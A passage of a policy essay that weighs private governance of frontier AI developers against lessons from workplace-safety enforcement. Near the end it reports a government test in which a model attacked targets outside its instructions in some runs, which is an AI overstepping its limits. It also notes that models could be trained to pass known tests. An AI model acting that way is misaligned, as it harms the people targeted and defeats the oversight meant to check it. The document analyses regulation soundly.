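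Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough and sees shortcomings in relying on lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

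Ball would have these bodies oversee the company as a whole instead of each model. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule for one model soon goes out of date. Oversight of the company could also cover models it uses only internally, where the incidents of 2026 began.

The proposal would weaken deterrence somewhat, since a certified developer would have less to fear from a lawsuit. The loss would be smaller for the worst disasters, because a judgment-proof developer would not have paid most of the damages anyway. The public would lose more in ordinary cases of misuse, such as a $10 million fraud, where the developer could have paid in full. The proposal would not have protected OpenAI or Anthropic from lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins, because the companies' own tests caused the break-ins, not a customer's misuse.

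Much depends on whether the private bodies can be strict without losing members. Developers choose which one to join and could favour the most lenient, much as companies have sometimes chosen lenient auditors. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a body's authority. Developers could also refuse to join any body, and those that refused might be the ones that most needed checking. For members, the threat of losing certification could be a stronger deterrent than a fixed fine of $1 million, because it would again expose them to lawsuits of any size.

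### What carries over from the workplace

The evidence on concealment applies strongly to AI. An inspector can see that a machine guard is missing, but only extensive tests reveal what a model will do, and the developer runs most of them. The case for requiring tests and letting outsiders repeat them is therefore stronger for AI developers than for most factories.

Random inspections reduced injuries in California, which suggests that regular outside checks might also help with AI developers. But the California inspectors knew which precautions to look for, such as a guard on a press, and many of the repairs they ordered had been known to work for decades. Nobody has an equally reliable list of precautions for advanced AI models, so an inspector can confirm that a developer kept its promises and still miss the danger.

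Managers' ignorance of other companies' fines probably doesn't extend to leading AI developers. There are only a handful of them, and all have lawyers who know the legal maximum, so the size of a fine may influence them more than it influenced the mostly small plants in the American environmental survey.

Publicity should matter, but perhaps for a different reason than in Johnson's study, where the response was strongest in unionised areas. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best are hard to replace and can easily move to a competitor, so a developer may worry that a publicised violation will drive them away.

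The workplace evidence is least useful for catastrophes. If six developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, researchers would expect six catastrophes in a century. A penalty that halved the risk would reduce that to three, but the numbers would be too small for researchers to be confident that the penalty had worked. Researchers could measure the effect of inspections in California only because injuries are far more common.

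AI developers can't learn from repeated catastrophes the way factories learn from repeated accidents. A factory fined for a crushed hand can fit guards before the next accident, and its competitors can do the same. An AI developer might not survive its first catastrophe, and even if the penalty made other developers more careful, it would come after the deaths it was meant to prevent. South Korea's approach of waiting for three deaths before imposing a penalty would therefore make little sense for AI developers.

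Smaller failures do repeat, and authorities can count them. Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated tests with some safeguards switched off and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). An authority could penalise a developer that used or released a model with a high failure rate, much as OSHA fines a factory for an unguarded press that has never hurt anyone. The authority would need to keep changing the tests, because a developer that knew them in advance could train its model to pass without making it safer.
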